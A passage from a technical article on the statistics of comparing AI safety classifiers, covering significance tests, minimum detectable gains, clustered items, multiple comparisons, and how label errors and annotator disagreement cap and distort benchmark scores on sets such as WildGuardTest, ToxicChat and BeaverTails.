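minimum detectable gain ≈ 2.8 × √(r / n).

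This is Miller's formula for the special case of one yes-or-no answer per item. The table applies it to four test sets and several values of r (own calculations). The last column divides the result for r = 8% by twice the prevalence to convert it to F1. This assumes that each classifier makes equal numbers of false alarms and misses, and that the gain reduces both equally.

| Test set | Items | r = 2% | r = 4% | r = 8% | r = 16% | r = 8%, in F1 points |
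|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AegisSafetyTest | 359 | 2.1 | 3.0 | 4.2 | 5.9 | 3.2 |
| WildGuardTest prompts | 1,725 | 1.0 | 1.3 | 1.9 | 2.7 | 2.2 |
| ToxicChat | 2,853 | 0.7 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.1 | 5.8 |
| BeaverTails | 3,021 | 0.7 | 1.0 | 1.4 | 2.0 | 1.3 |

At r = 8%, detecting a gain of one accuracy point takes about 6,300 items, more than any of these sets has. Halving the gain to be detected quadruples the number of items needed, and halving r halves that number.

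ToxicChat seems precise by accuracy, but it is the least precise of the four by F1 because so few of its prompts are harmful. But an r of 8% is probably too high for this set, because two classifiers with an F1 of 80 would each make mistakes on about 5% of the prompts and so could disagree on at most 10%. With r = 4%, the minimum detectable gain is 4.1 F1 points, which is still larger than most gains developers announce.

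The 8% is an assumption, with some support from *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025). Wang compared more than a hundred thousand pairs of language models and found that the variance of the paired difference was usually close to p(1 − p), the variance of a single model's score. That implies an r of about 8% at 91% accuracy. But the tests in Wang's data check whether answers are correct, in areas such as coding and mathematics, and Wang cautions that the pattern may not hold elsewhere.

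Discordant shares vary widely among safety classifiers. In Majhi and colleagues' comparison on 5,924 prompts, two closely related detectors disagreed on 1.3% of prompts, while Mamba and WildGuard disagreed on 35% (own calculations from the published counts). WildGuard had not been trained on that set's jailbreak data and scored far lower than Mamba. Anyone with access to both classifiers can measure this share, r, before labelling the items, because it depends only on whether the two answers differ.

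Ignoring the pairing would overstate the number of items required. If the classifiers' mistakes are treated as independent, distinguishing 90% from 91% accuracy takes about 13,500 items, more than twice as many as in the paired calculation with r = 8% (own calculation). *evalci* (2026), a Python library for comparing language models, includes a calculator based on the independent version and a simulation that can account for items being hard for both models. Its developers cite a 2020 finding by Dallas Card and colleagues that standard-size language-processing test sets have too little power to detect many of the gains that papers report as significant.

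Low power also inflates the gains that pass the test. If the true gain is one accuracy point on 1,725 items with r = 8%, the standard error is 0.68 points and the test would detect the gain only 31% of the time. An observed gain must be at least 1.3 points to be significant, so every significant gain would overstate the true one by at least a third (own calculations). If developers mainly publish significant leads, those leads will probably be smaller when retested on new items.

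A non-significant result does not show that two classifiers are equally good, so it is not enough to support a claim that a small model "matches" a larger one. To support that claim, developers should choose in advance the largest difference they would consider negligible, then show that the whole interval for the difference lies within that margin. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) uses equivalence tests of this kind, with margins fixed beforehand.

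### Test items, training seeds and repeated runs

Papers sometimes print a score with a plus-or-minus figure without saying whether the test items, the training seed or the run varied. (A training seed is the number that starts the random choices in training, such as the order of the examples.) The meaning of the figure depends on which of these varied.

| What varies | Question it answers | What it leaves open |
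|---|---|---|
| Test items | Would this trained classifier still lead on other items from the same source? | Whether retraining would produce an equally good classifier |
| Training seeds | Does the training method reliably raise the score on these items? | Whether the lead would hold on other items |
| Repeated runs of one trained classifier | How much does the score change when the classifier answers the same items again? | Whether the lead would survive either new items or retraining |

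Even when five training runs all beat an older classifier, they may all benefit from the same lucky items. Suppose a developer trains a new classifier with five seeds, tests each version on the same 359 prompts, and finds that they beat the older classifier by 3, 4, 4, 4 and 5 prompts. A t-test across the seeds gives a p-value below 0.001 because the lead hardly varies. But if a typical version disagrees with the older classifier on 8% of the prompts, or about 29, McNemar's test for a lead of four gives only z = 0.7 (invented figures, own calculation). If the 359 prompts happen to suit the new training method, they suit it in every run, so adding more seeds would not reveal the problem.

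Wang makes the point with a simpler example. On 100 true-or-false questions, one model gets 50 right and another gets 52, and each model repeats its own answers on every run. The scores don't vary between runs, but the number of correct answers has a standard deviation of 5 across different draws of 100 questions, so a lead of two is well within sampling variation.

A lead that holds across test items may still disappear when the model is retrained with a different seed. Wang compared models that differed only in their training seed and, on one question-answering benchmark, found more significant differences than chance would produce, so some seeds had produced better models. He et al. state that their intervals cover variation in test items but not in training seeds, and they list a single seed for each training stage. Their test therefore supports a conclusion about the classifier they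 trained, but a conclusion about the training method would also require several seeds.

Repeated runs matter less for most harm classifiers than for chatbots. A classifier that compares the probabilities of "safe" and "unsafe" as its next token gives essentially the same answer every time. If a classifier writes out its reasoning first and picks its words at random, its verdict may change between runs. Miller recommends using the token probabilities where possible, and otherwise averaging several answers per item. In one of Miller's examples, which has 198 questions and answers that vary a lot, collecting ten answers per question instead of one reduces the minimum detectable gain from 13.2 to 7.5 points. Most of that reduction is lost if the answers hardly vary.

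Miller advises against reducing noise by lowering the temperature, the setting that controls how randomly a model picks its words. Lowering it changes the model under test and can even increase the variation between items. Developers should test a classifier at the temperature operators will use.

### Items that share a source

The formulas so far assume that test items are independent, but many safety test sets contain groups of related items. A set may include a plain request and several jailbreak versions of it, or several answers to the same prompt. If a classifier misclassifies the original request, it will probably get the related items wrong too, so five versions of one request provide less information than five unrelated requests.

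Miller measured how much the standard error grows on general language-model tests when the calculation accounts for related questions. It became 3.05 times as large on DROP but only 1.10 times as large on RACE-H, both reading tests with several questions about the same passage. On MGSM, which translates the same mathematics questions into several languages, it became 1.88 times as large.

For groups of equal size, the variance grows by a factor of 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of items per group and ρ is the correlation within groups. In a paired comparison, ρ is the within-group correlation of the difference between the two classifiers' results on each item. If 1,725 items came in groups of five with ρ = 0.3, the variance would be 2.2 times as large. The set would give the same precision as about 784 independent items, and the minimum detectable gain at r = 8% would rise from 1.9 to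 2.8 points (own calculation with assumed values).

A cluster bootstrap deals with this by drawing whole groups instead of single items in step 2 above. He and colleagues grouped requests, answers and edited images that came from the same original, then resampled the groups. Their 2,903 test answers came from only 1,730 groups. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* likewise resamples whole questions, keeping each question's paraphrases together. The method works only if a test set's makers publish which items belong together.

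*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* also cites a 2026 finding by Solomon Messing that typical evaluation pipelines report standard errors 40% to 60% too small. A reported z of 1.96 would then correspond to a true z between 0.8 and 1.2, far from significant (own calculation). The finding may not apply to every harm classifier, but it is a good reason to be suspicious of a result that only just passes the 5% threshold.

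### Many test sets and many rivals

A paper that compares a new classifier with five rivals on six test sets makes 30 comparisons. If all six classifiers were equally good and the comparisons were independent, there would be a 79% chance of at least one significant result at the 5% level (own calculation). Real comparisons share items and models, so the figure differs, but a few significant results among 30 are still weak evidence that the new classifier is better.

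Holm's correction keeps the chance of any false positive across all comparisons at or below 5%. The analyst sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and compares the smallest with 0.05 / m, where m is the number of comparisons. If it passes, the analyst compares the next with 0.05 / (m − 1), and so on until one fails. That one and all larger p-values count as non-significant. For four comparisons with p-values of 0.004, 0.015, 0.030 and 0.200, the thresholds are 0.0125, 0.0167, 0.025 and 0.05. The first two pass and the third fails, even though it is below 0.05.

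The correction can change whether a published gain is statistically significant. He et al. report a lead of 0.81 points with an interval entirely above zero, but a corrected p-value of 0.053. The result also depends on which comparisons the analyst includes, so *evalci* corrects for every pair of models by default to prevent users from leaving out comparisons that went badly. It also offers the Benjamini–Hochberg method, which is less strict because it limits the expected share of false positives among the significant results instead of the chance of having any.

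Developers can also make many comparisons without reporting them, such as by scoring several saved versions of a classifier on the test set and publishing the best. If five versions are equally good and each pair disagrees on 4% of 1,725 items, the best would score about 0.4 accuracy points above their average by luck alone (own calculation, assuming normally distributed scores). Majhi and colleagues checked this for Mamba by comparing the version that did best on separate validation data with the one that did best on the test set. The two differed by at most 0.1 F1 points on the three jailbreak sets but by 1.9 points on a toxicity set.

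Averaging over test sets means fewer comparisons, but the average can be noisier than accuracy on a single test set with the same total number of items. ToxicChat, WildGuardTest, OpenAI Moderation and AegisSafetyTest have 6,617 prompts in total. At r = 8% on each, the minimum detectable gain would be 1.0 accuracy point if the average were weighted by items and 1.3 points if the test sets were weighted equally. With equal weights, AegisSafetyTest would contribute 65% of the variance with only 5% of the prompts (own calculations).

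### Small test sets

The 1.96 rule relies on the central limit theorem, according to which the average of many independent draws is approximately normally distributed. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, tested how well this approximation works on small test sets. They simulated results from models whose true accuracy they knew, then counted how often 95% intervals contained that accuracy. With 100 items, the usual intervals did so only 92.5% of the time. Ordinary bootstrap intervals also fell short, and allowing for groups of related items did not fix the problem.

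The failure is easiest to see with a perfect score, which several classifiers have on SimpleSafetyTests. If a classifier catches all 100 prompts, p(1 − p) is zero and so is the standard error. Bootstrapping gives the same result, because every resample is perfect too. Bowyer and colleagues recommend either the Wilson interval, which still has some width when the score is 0% or 100%, or a simple Bayesian interval. For 100 out of 100, the Wilson interval runs from 96.3% to 100% (own calculation). For measures such as F1, they favour Bayesian methods, which are easier to adapt to scores that aren't simple averages.

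A test set with several hundred items can still be small for measuring F1. Recall on the XSTest responses is computed from only 78 harmful items, and splitting them by type of harm would leave even fewer in each category.

When two classifiers disagree on only a few items, the exact version of McNemar's test uses coin-toss probabilities instead of the normal approximation. If all the disagreements favour the same classifier, five of them give a p-value of 0.063 and six give 0.031, so two classifiers that disagree on five items or fewer cannot differ significantly at the 5% level. On SimpleSafetyTests, a classifier that misses five of the 100 prompts has an F1 of 97.4, so a score of 97.4 or higher does not differ significantly from a perfect 100 (own calculations).

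## How wrong labels cap scores and shrink gaps

A significance test can show that a new classifier matches the test labels more often than an older one, but not that the labels are right. On the WildGuardTest prompts, one F1 point corresponds to 14 to 17 items. The three people who labelled each prompt split two to one on roughly a third of the prompts, more than 500 in all, so a small lead can easily come from prompts like these.

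### From kappa to a score ceiling

The estimate of a third comes from a published agreement figure. Rao and colleagues had three annotators label every WildGuardTest item independently and used the majority answer. They report agreement as Fleiss' kappa, with values of 0.55 for prompt harm, 0.72 for refusal and 0.50 for response harm. Kappa measures agreement beyond what chance would produce:

kappa = (A − C) / (1 − C).

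A is the share of annotator pairs that agree, and C is the share that would agree if everyone answered at random in the observed proportions. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance agreement.

About 44% of the prompts are harmful, so two random answers would match with a probability of 0.44² + 0.56², or 0.51. A kappa of 0.55 then means that 78% of pairs of answers agree and 22% disagree. When three people split on a yes-or-no question, two of the three pairs disagree, so 22% of pairs disagreeing means that people split on 33% of prompts (own calculation, ignoring "unsure" answers).

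We can estimate the annotators' accuracy from their disagreement if we assume that each has the same probability a of being right on every prompt and that their errors are independent. Two annotators disagree when exactly one of them is wrong, so 2a(1 − a) = 0.22 and a is about 0.87. The majority is right when at least two of the three annotators are, which has a probability of 3a² − 2a³, or about 0.96.

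That 96% is the label accuracy, q, the probability that a test label matches the verdict it is meant to record. It is also the score ceiling for accuracy, because a perfect classifier would disagree with about 75 of the 1,699 labels. A classifier right on a share t of the items would score tq + (1 − t)(1 − q), so a measured accuracy of 90% would correspond to a true accuracy of about 94% (own calculations).

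Response harm has a lower kappa but a higher accuracy ceiling, about 98%. Only 17% of the responses are harmful, so chance agreement is high and a kappa of 0.50 means just 14% of pairs disagree. For refusal, the ceiling would be 98% to 99% if a third to a half of the responses are refusals (own calculations with the same assumptions).

F1 ceilings differ because even a low rate of random errors among many harmless items produces many false "harmful" labels, and a perfect classifier is scored as missing every one of them. The table gives a perfect classifier's F1 when labels are wrong at the same rate in both classes (own calculation).

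| Test set | Harmful labels | 1% wrong | 2% wrong | 5% wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BeaverTails | 57% | 99.1 | 98.3 | 95.7 |
| WildGuardTest prompts | 44% | 98.9 | 97.7 | 94.3 |
| WildGuardTest responses | 17% | 96.9 | 93.7 | 82.9 |
| ToxicChat | 13% | 95.9 | 91.6 | 76.4 |

Of the four benchmarks, ToxicChat is the most sensitive to wrong labels. Inan and colleagues say its labels come from a strict majority vote in which at least three annotators had to agree, which should make errors rare. The larger HaloGuard 1.0 classifier scores 84.5 on it, and a perfect classifier could reach that score only if random errors affected no more than about 3.5% of the labels (own calculation). If the true error rate is higher, HaloGuard must be matching some of the wrong labels.

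### Hard items lower the ceiling

In *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026) divide labelling errors into three parts. Some errors come from the item, because some items are harder to label than others. In the sentence "There is a bird in a cage that can talk", even a careful reader can't be sure whether the bird or the cage can talk. Others come from lasting differences between annotators, such as how much medical knowledge they have. The rest are momentary slips, where a tired or distracted annotator gives a different answer the second time. Chew and colleagues fitted a model of these errors to judgments about whether one sentence follows from another, and found evidence of all three.

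A majority vote among three people removes most careless labeling errors, because they seldom slip on the same item. It removes far fewer errors on items that people tend to misread in the same way.

The next table shows how much this matters for the WildGuardTest prompts. In every row, 22% of annotator pairs disagree and kappa is 0.55, but the disagreement falls on a smaller and harder group of prompts in each successive row. I calculated the rows using invented difficulty levels, assuming that annotators are always right on the other prompts.

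| Share of prompts that are hard | Each annotator right on a hard prompt | Majority right on a hard prompt | Label accuracy over all prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 87% | 96% | 96% |
| 69% | 80% | 90% | 93% |
| 53% | 70% | 78% | 89% |
| 46% | 60% | 65% | 84% |
| 44% | 50% | 50% | 78% |

So the 96% is a best case. The same kappa is compatible with a ceiling of 78%, at which the labels on nearly half of the prompts would be no better than random. A ceiling that low is unlikely, since an F1 of 89 on these prompts already implies an accuracy of about 90%, which a classifier could then reach only by matching many of the wrong labels. But a ceiling around 90% would not be surprising, and it would leave little room for further gains from classifying prompts correctly.

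More generally, *Don't Label Twice* (Dorner and Hardt, 2024) points out that, for a given average annotator accuracy, majority voting helps most when all items are equally hard. If annotators are always right on some items and always wrong on others, voting does not help at all.

Kappa can't detect mistakes that all the annotators share. If all three label the same disguised jailbreak harmless, they agree perfectly. Kappa therefore can't establish a minimum label accuracy. The only way to do that is to check the labels again.

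### What audits have found

To limit labeling errors in WildGuardTest, Rao and colleagues recruited annotators online and admitted only those who agreed with the researchers on at least 80% of a screening task. Annotators could answer "unsure", which explains the 26 prompts without a label. The researchers then ran GPT-4 on the whole set and checked by hand the items where its answer differed from the annotators' majority answer. This check can catch any mistake that GPT-4 doesn't share with the annotators.

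*Unmasking and Improving Data Credibility* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2023) reports a larger search, covering 11 sets of safety and toxicity labels. Its algorithm converts each text to a vector, finds the most similar texts, and flags the label if it conflicts with theirs. It flagged 7.0% of the labels in BeaverTails, 4.5% in SafeRLHF and 4.8% of the toxicity labels in Civil Comments, a collection of about two million online comments. One flagged BeaverTails item is labelled "unsafe" although the assistant, asked how to hack Amazon to get free books, replies that there is no legal way to do it.

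Zhu and colleagues also report error rates of 15.1% and 12.4% for two Anthropic datasets, but those rates are a poor measure of the annotators' accuracy because the researchers introduced some of the errors when they converted the data to yes-or-no labels. In one dataset, they labelled the better conversation of each pair harmless, even if both were harmful. In the other, they gave each exchange the label of the whole conversation it came from.

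People did not verify most of the flagged labels, but for Civil Comments, in-house annotators rechecked 1,000 comments that the algorithm had flagged and 1,000 chosen at random from those it had not. They found 604 wrong labels. Of these, 415 (68.7%) were among the flagged comments, a share that Zhu and colleagues report as the hit rate.

That rate holds only for a sample in which half of the comments are flagged. Unflagged comments make up about 95% of the full dataset, and the annotators rejected 189 of 1,000 labels in that group. Weighting the two groups by their real sizes gives an error rate of about 20%, and the algorithm would catch only a tenth of those errors (own calculation). The 20% probably includes many borderline cases, because the team counted a comment as toxic if at least 30% of its original raters had called it toxic. Still, the 4.8% of labels that the algorithm flagged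 is a poor guide to how many a second group of people would reject.

*Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2021), an older study of image labels, found the same problem. Experts reviewed photographs from ImageNet, a standard image collection, including some that an algorithm had not flagged. About 16% of the unflagged images had wrong labels, and 89% of the collection was unflagged, so an audit of flagged images alone would have missed errors in about 14% of all images.

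Auditors make mistakes as well. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026), another study of image test sets, measured this by slipping in 30 items whose correct answer was known. The annotator never rejected a correct label but accepted 29% of the wrong ones. If f_w is the share of correct labels that an auditor rejects and f_c the share of wrong labels that the auditor accepts, the corrected error rate is

p = (p_obs − f_w) / (1 − f_w − f_c),

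where p_obs is the share of labels that the auditor rejected. For this annotator, an observed error rate of 10% would become 14%. An equally lenient auditor who also rejected 5% of correct labels would have a corrected rate of only 7.6% (own calculations). With just 30 control items, both shares are rough.

Two recent audits of safety data avoid the problem of checking only flagged items. *Safety-Flag* (Hu, 2026) drew 25 items from each of six test sets, including BeaverTails and WildGuard, with equal numbers of harmful and harmless items. Two AI models labelled the items without seeing the existing labels. Their kappas with those labels were 0.89 and 0.87. On balanced data, this means they disagreed with about 5.5% and 6.5% of the labels, or eight to ten items (own calculation). A perfect judge scored against labels that were 96% accurate would have a kappa of about 0.91, so Hu's result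 fits the upper rows of the table on hard prompts better than the lower ones.

However, the two models may share the annotators' mistakes. Their kappa with each other was 0.92, higher than either had with the labels. On one of the test sets in *Hard or Mislabeled?*, a pair of AI judges together flagged only 1 of the 14 labels that a human annotator had called wrong.

In *ATBench* (2026), five members of the research team reviewed all 1,000 records of AI agents at work in their safety test set and changed the safe-or-unsafe verdict for only five records. The rate is low partly because earlier filtering had removed many obvious errors, and partly because the reviewers were judging whether an existing label had enough support, which is an easier standard to meet than matching an independent answer. They still made 165 corrections to the finer labels that describe the type of risk and harm, so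 they were not simply approving every label.

Error rates from 0.5% to 20% therefore depend as much on the audit's design as on the data. A reader who wants to estimate q for a particular test set should look for an audit that checked a random sample, hid the existing labels from the auditors, and applied the original annotators' safety policy.

### Rechecking only the items a classifier got wrong

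The easiest way for developers to look for label errors is to check the items where their own classifier disagrees with the label. Many of these labels are wrong, but correcting only those gives that classifier an advantage over other classifiers.

In a hypothetical test set of 1,000 items, 50 labels are wrong. Two classifiers, A and B, are each right on 92% of the items, with independent errors, so both score 87.8% against the original labels. A's developers recheck the 122 items that A appears to have got wrong and correct the 46 label errors they find. They don't recheck the other four mislabeled items, because A made the same mistake as the annotators on those.

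A's score rises to 92.4%, but B's rises only to 91.7% because B was wrong on some of the 46 items and loses credit for them. The recheck therefore gives A a 0.7-point lead over an equally good classifier, even though every correction was right (own calculation).

In *CourtGuard*, Suleymanov, Bayramov and colleagues (2026) did such an audit with their classifier of the same name, in which language models debate, citing written safety policies. They examined items where CourtGuard disagreed with the label and changed a label only if three human auditors all sided with CourtGuard. They changed 14.7% of the labels in their BeaverTails sample and 14.4% in their ToxicChat sample, then scored every classifier again.

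| Classifier | BeaverTails accuracy, before and after | ToxicChat accuracy, before and after | ToxicChat F1, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| CourtGuard (GPT-OSS-20B, two rounds) | 75 → 89 | 72 → 86 | 58 → 78 |
| WildGuard | 80 → 89 | 66 → 77 | 53 → 66 |
| Llama Guard 4 | 50 → 63 | 69 → 77 | 49 → 57 |
| ShieldGemma 9B | 18 → 33 | 67 → 71 | 24 → 22 |

CourtGuard gained 14 accuracy points on both sets, almost exactly the share of labels that changed. The procedure guarantees this, since every change turns one of CourtGuard's errors into a correct answer. On ToxicChat, its F1 lead over WildGuard grew from 5 points to 12.

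ShieldGemma 9B gained even more from the audit on BeaverTails (15 points), although it catches only 13% of the harmful items there. A classifier that flags so little can gain that much only if nearly all the label changes were from "harmful" to "harmless" (own inference from the scores).

Requiring three auditors to agree makes each correction more credible, but it can't make up for how the items were chosen. The auditors applied policies from OpenAI and the industry consortium MLCommons instead of the original annotators' instructions, so some changes may reflect different views of what counts as harmful.

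The GPT-4 recheck of WildGuardTest has a milder form of the same bias. Any label that Rao and colleagues changed after the inspection can only have moved towards GPT-4's answer, and they then scored GPT-4 on the same set. GPT-4 scored 87.9 on prompts, one point below WildGuard, and led WildGuard by 1.9 points on responses.

Using several models instead of one to choose which items get checked spreads the advantage more evenly, though errors that all the models share still go unnoticed. Philippov, Salman and colleagues (2026) did this in *English Word Sense Disambiguation in 2026*, for a test in which models choose the right dictionary sense of a word. Three lexicographers independently reviewed the items the models flagged, changing 211 labels and removing 56 items. The lexicographers' kappa on the hard items was only 0.54, close to that of the WildGuardTest annotators.

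To compare two classifiers fairly, auditors can recheck all the discordant items, whichever classifier the label favours.

### Random label errors shrink a gap

A wrong label on a discordant item gives the point to the classifier that made the mistake. Suppose that the better classifier alone is truly right on B items and the worse one alone on W items, and that each label is correct with probability q, whichever classifier is right. The better classifier then collects an average of qB + (1 − q)W points and the worse one qW + (1 − q)B. The difference is

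(2q − 1)(B − W).

Dorner and Hardt prove the same result in terms of accuracy. With independent errors, a true gap e becomes an expected observed gap of (2q − 1)e, which is smaller but keeps its sign as long as labels are right more than half the time.

Wrong labels shrink the measured gap but leave the number of discordant items the same, so the noise in the comparison hardly changes. The number of items needed to detect the gap grows by a factor of about 1 / (2q − 1)². The last column below starts from the 6,300 items needed to detect a true gain of one accuracy point when 8% of items are discordant (own calculations).

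| Label accuracy, q | Expected observed gap for a true gap of 1 point | Growth in items needed | Items needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1.00 | 1.00 | 6,300 |
| 98% | 0.96 | 1.09 | 6,800 |
| 96% | 0.92 | 1.18 | 7,400 |
| 90% | 0.80 | 1.56 | 9,800 |
| 80% | 0.60 | 2.78 | 17,400 |

At 96%, the loss is minor. But q should be the label accuracy on discordant items, which is likely to be lower than the test-set average because classifiers tend to disagree on the same hard items that divide annotators. Suppose that 75 of 1,725 labels are wrong, including 28 of the 138 labels on discordant items. Label accuracy is then 96% overall but only 80% on the discordant items, and a true lead of 18 items would appear as a lead of about 11.

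Random label errors therefore make a real gain harder to show. If a lead is significant despite them, the true lead is probably larger, leaving aside the inflation that comes from publishing only significant results. This conclusion depends on the errors being independent of which classifier is right.

### When label errors reverse the order

Dorner and Hardt also treat the case where errors are not independent. Let q_b be the label accuracy on items that only the better classifier gets right, and q_w the label accuracy on items that only the worse one gets right. The expected observed gap is then proportional to

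(2q_b − 1)B − (2q_w − 1)W.

The better classifier keeps its lead, on average, if and only if

2q_b − 1 > (2q_w − 1) × W / B.

Since W is smaller than B, the better classifier still scores higher whenever q_b is at least as high as q_w. The ranking reverses if the labels are sufficiently less reliable on the items where the better classifier is right.

The two invented comparisons from the discussion of McNemar's test show how much less accurate labels must be on the items only the new classifier gets right for the order to reverse. In the first, only the new classifier is right on 78 items and only the older one on 60. If labels are 95% accurate on the 60, the order reverses once their accuracy on the 78 falls below 85%. At 80%, the older and worse classifier would lead by about seven items. In the second comparison, the counts are 28 and 10. If labels are again 95% accurate on the older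 classifier's items, their accuracy on the 28 would have to fall below 66% (own calculations). The new classifier's true lead is 18 items in both comparisons, but it is much harder to overturn when the two classifiers disagree on fewer items.

Adding test items makes a reversed order look more certain without correcting it. Using more annotators per item can help if most of them get the item right, because a larger vote then brings q_b and q_w closer together.

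Dorner and Hardt consider it normal for q_b to be higher than q_w. The items that a good classifier gets wrong tend to be hard, so annotators will often get them wrong too. They name one clear exception, a worse classifier that was trained on parts of the test set and so learned the wrong labels in it.

A classifier can learn the mistakes in a test set's labels without seeing any test items if its training labels contain the same kinds of mistakes, for example because the same annotators or the same AI model produced both. Chew and colleagues distinguish momentary slips from errors caused by misleading items or an annotator's lasting habits. Only the second kind follows a pattern, so a classifier can learn those errors from one batch of labels and repeat them on the next, but it can't learn to predict slips on new items.

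A classifier can score above the ceiling by repeating the annotators' mistakes. Suppose that 5% of the test labels are wrong, so that a perfect classifier scores 95.0%. Another classifier is right on 97% of the correctly labelled items and repeats 60% of the annotators' mistakes. It scores 0.95 × 97% + 0.05 × 60%, or 95.2%, although its true accuracy is only 94.2% (own calculation).

Small gains are especially easy to produce by copying labeling mistakes. Each mistake a classifier copies raises its score by one item and lowers its true accuracy by one item. If about 75 of the WildGuardTest prompt labels are wrong, a classifier that copied 15 more of them than its predecessor would gain about one F1 point.

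Rao and colleagues used GPT-4 to label the synthetic prompts and responses in WildGuard's training data. In a check of 500 items, they found that GPT-4's labels matched the annotators' majority on 92% of prompts but only 82% of responses. A classifier trained on these labels can learn GPT-4's labeling tendencies, and the researchers also used GPT-4 to choose which test labels to recheck.

The scores of BeaverDam, a 7-billion-parameter classifier trained only on BeaverTails, show the pattern one would expect from learned labelling habits. The F1 scores below are from Rao and colleagues.

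| Response set | BeaverDam | WildGuard | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| BeaverTails | 89.9 | 84.4 | 83.0 |
| SafeRLHF | 72.1 | 64.2 | 67.9 |
| XSTest | 83.6 | 94.7 | 91.3 |
| WildGuardTest | 63.4 | 75.4 | 77.3 |
| HarmBench | 58.4 | 86.3 | 86.1 |

BeaverDam scores higher than both rivals on BeaverTails and SafeRLHF, but lower than both on the other three sets. Liu, Huang and colleagues note that SafeRLHF uses the same prompts as BeaverTails. Zhu and colleagues estimate that 15.4% of truly harmless items in BeaverTails are labelled harmful and 11.1% of truly harmful items are labelled harmless. At those error rates, a perfect classifier would have an F1 of about 89 (own calculation), slightly below BeaverDam's 89.9.

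The estimate may well be too high because it assumes that similar texts have the same true label, but in BeaverTails an answer and a refusal on the same topic can look very similar. BeaverDam may also have learned a legitimate safety policy or be adapted to this type of text. The scores can't distinguish between these explanations.

Another experiment by Zhu and colleagues comes closer to isolating the effect. They trained two small language models, BERT and GPT-2, on the original labels, then tested each on all the test items and again on only those whose labels the algorithm accepted.

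| Dataset and test items | BERT, accuracy | GPT-2, accuracy | Lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| BeaverTails, all items | 88.4 | 86.2 | BERT by 2.3 |
| BeaverTails, accepted labels only | 91.6 | 90.3 | BERT by 1.3 |
| SafeRLHF, all items | 86.0 | 88.4 | GPT-2 by 2.4 |
| SafeRLHF, accepted labels only | 90.2 | 91.6 | GPT-2 by 1.4 |

Leaving out the suspect labels raised every score by three to four points, as expected given the ceiling, although some of the omitted items were probably hard rather than mislabeled. Both leads shrank by about a point, whereas they should have grown if the label errors had been random. On each dataset, then, nearly half of the leading model's advantage came from agreeing more often with labels that the algorithm flagged as wrong.

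## When annotators and policies disagree about what is harmful

Label accuracy only makes sense if every test item has one correct label. This assumption holds for slips, such as when someone misreads a refusal and marks it "unsafe" but would correct the label on a second look. But two people can also read a response carefully, understand it the same way and still disagree about whether it is harmful, and they would give the same answers if asked again.

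Written policies also differ. *FlexGuard* (Ding, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of X, which allows consensual adult content if it is properly labeled, while some Reddit communities restrict sexual content. Annotators who applied each set of rules perfectly would give the same post opposite labels.

Rechecking labels removes mistakes, but it can't produce a single correct label when annotators hold different views or policies conflict. In those cases, researchers can at most report how many people hold each view, or which label follows from a named policy. Makers of a test set with one label per item have to choose between the views or policies, and a classifier can score higher by favoring the same ones.

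### Why annotators disagree

Oesterling, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability*, tried to infer the causes of disagreement from the labels alone. For each annotator, they fitted a short list of rules that predicts the person's labels from what a text contains, such as a mention of a weapon. They then compared these rules with rules fitted to safety experts' labels. Their human data came from DICES, in which 123 people each rated the safety of the chatbot's response in 350 conversations.

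Some raters misunderstood the task and marked a conversation unsafe whenever the user wrote something harmful, even if the chatbot responded safely. Others objected when the chatbot changed the subject instead of refusing, or asked a friendly follow-up question about a harmful topic. Experts labeled these responses safe, but the policy didn't clearly cover them. Ratings also differed between groups. When a user argued that the Earth is flat and the chatbot kindly steered the conversation to Mount Everest, millennials tended to rate the response unsafe, while older raters were more likely to accept it.

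If annotators disagree because of a misunderstanding, they need better training. If the policy is vague, it needs clearer wording, and if annotators hold different values, someone has to decide whose view should count. Majority voting treats all three kinds of disagreement the same way. The fitted rules are only approximate, and reproduced between 71% and 83% of the labels in tests on language models acting as annotators.

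Those language models also disagreed with each other. When Oesterling and colleagues had five models from two families label the BeaverTails responses about drugs, weapons and banned substances, each pair of models disagreed on 10% to 20% of them, even within the same family. Human annotators would probably disagree more, since earlier studies found less disagreement among models than among people. If the models' rate held for the 3,021 BeaverTails responses that most papers use, 300 to 600 labels would depend on which model did the labelling, while 30 to 41 corrections are enough to gain an F1 point (own calculation). The rate may differ for other kinds of harm.

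Automatic judges also disagree because their developers built them to measure different things. *Do Encoders Suffice?* (2026) compares seven of them and reports a kappa of only 0.23. StrongReject, which mainly measures how far a response complies with a harmful request, differs systematically from the Llama Guard models, which detect listed categories of harm.

People's reasons for calling content harmful can fall outside the listed categories. Wang, Díaz and colleagues (2025), in *Just a Strange Pic*, asked 637 people to rate 1,000 AI-generated images and analysed the 5,372 comments they left. Annotators mentioned fear, disgust, distorted faces and red paint that looked like blood. They also consistently rated the harm to others as greater than the harm to themselves, so the wording of the question affects the label. The study covers images, not text, and a third of the annotators left no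 comments. Still, it suggests that a list of harm categories doesn't capture everything people mean by "harmful".

### Scoring a classifier against each person

Gordon, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *The Disagreement Deconvolution*, proposed a way to remove slips from the labels while keeping the real disagreements. They define an annotator's primary label as the one that person would give most often if they labelled the same item many times. The method compares the classifier with these primary labels instead of with the majority vote:

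1. Estimate how often annotators contradict themselves. If an annotator departs from their primary label with probability p, two labels by that person for the same item differ with probability r = 2p(1 − p). Solving for p gives p = (1 − √(1 − 2r)) / 2.
2. Correct the votes. If a share v of annotators called a comment toxic, the estimated share whose primary label is "toxic" is (v − p) / (1 − 2p), with negative results set to zero.
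3. Draw about ten labels per item in the corrected proportions.
4. Compare the classifier's answer with each of those labels, using any standard measure.

Gordon and colleagues applied this to the Jigsaw toxicity data, which come from the Civil Comments collection. The data include about 100,000 repeat labels, but too few per comment to estimate p for each person and item, so the researchers pooled comments on which annotators were similarly divided.

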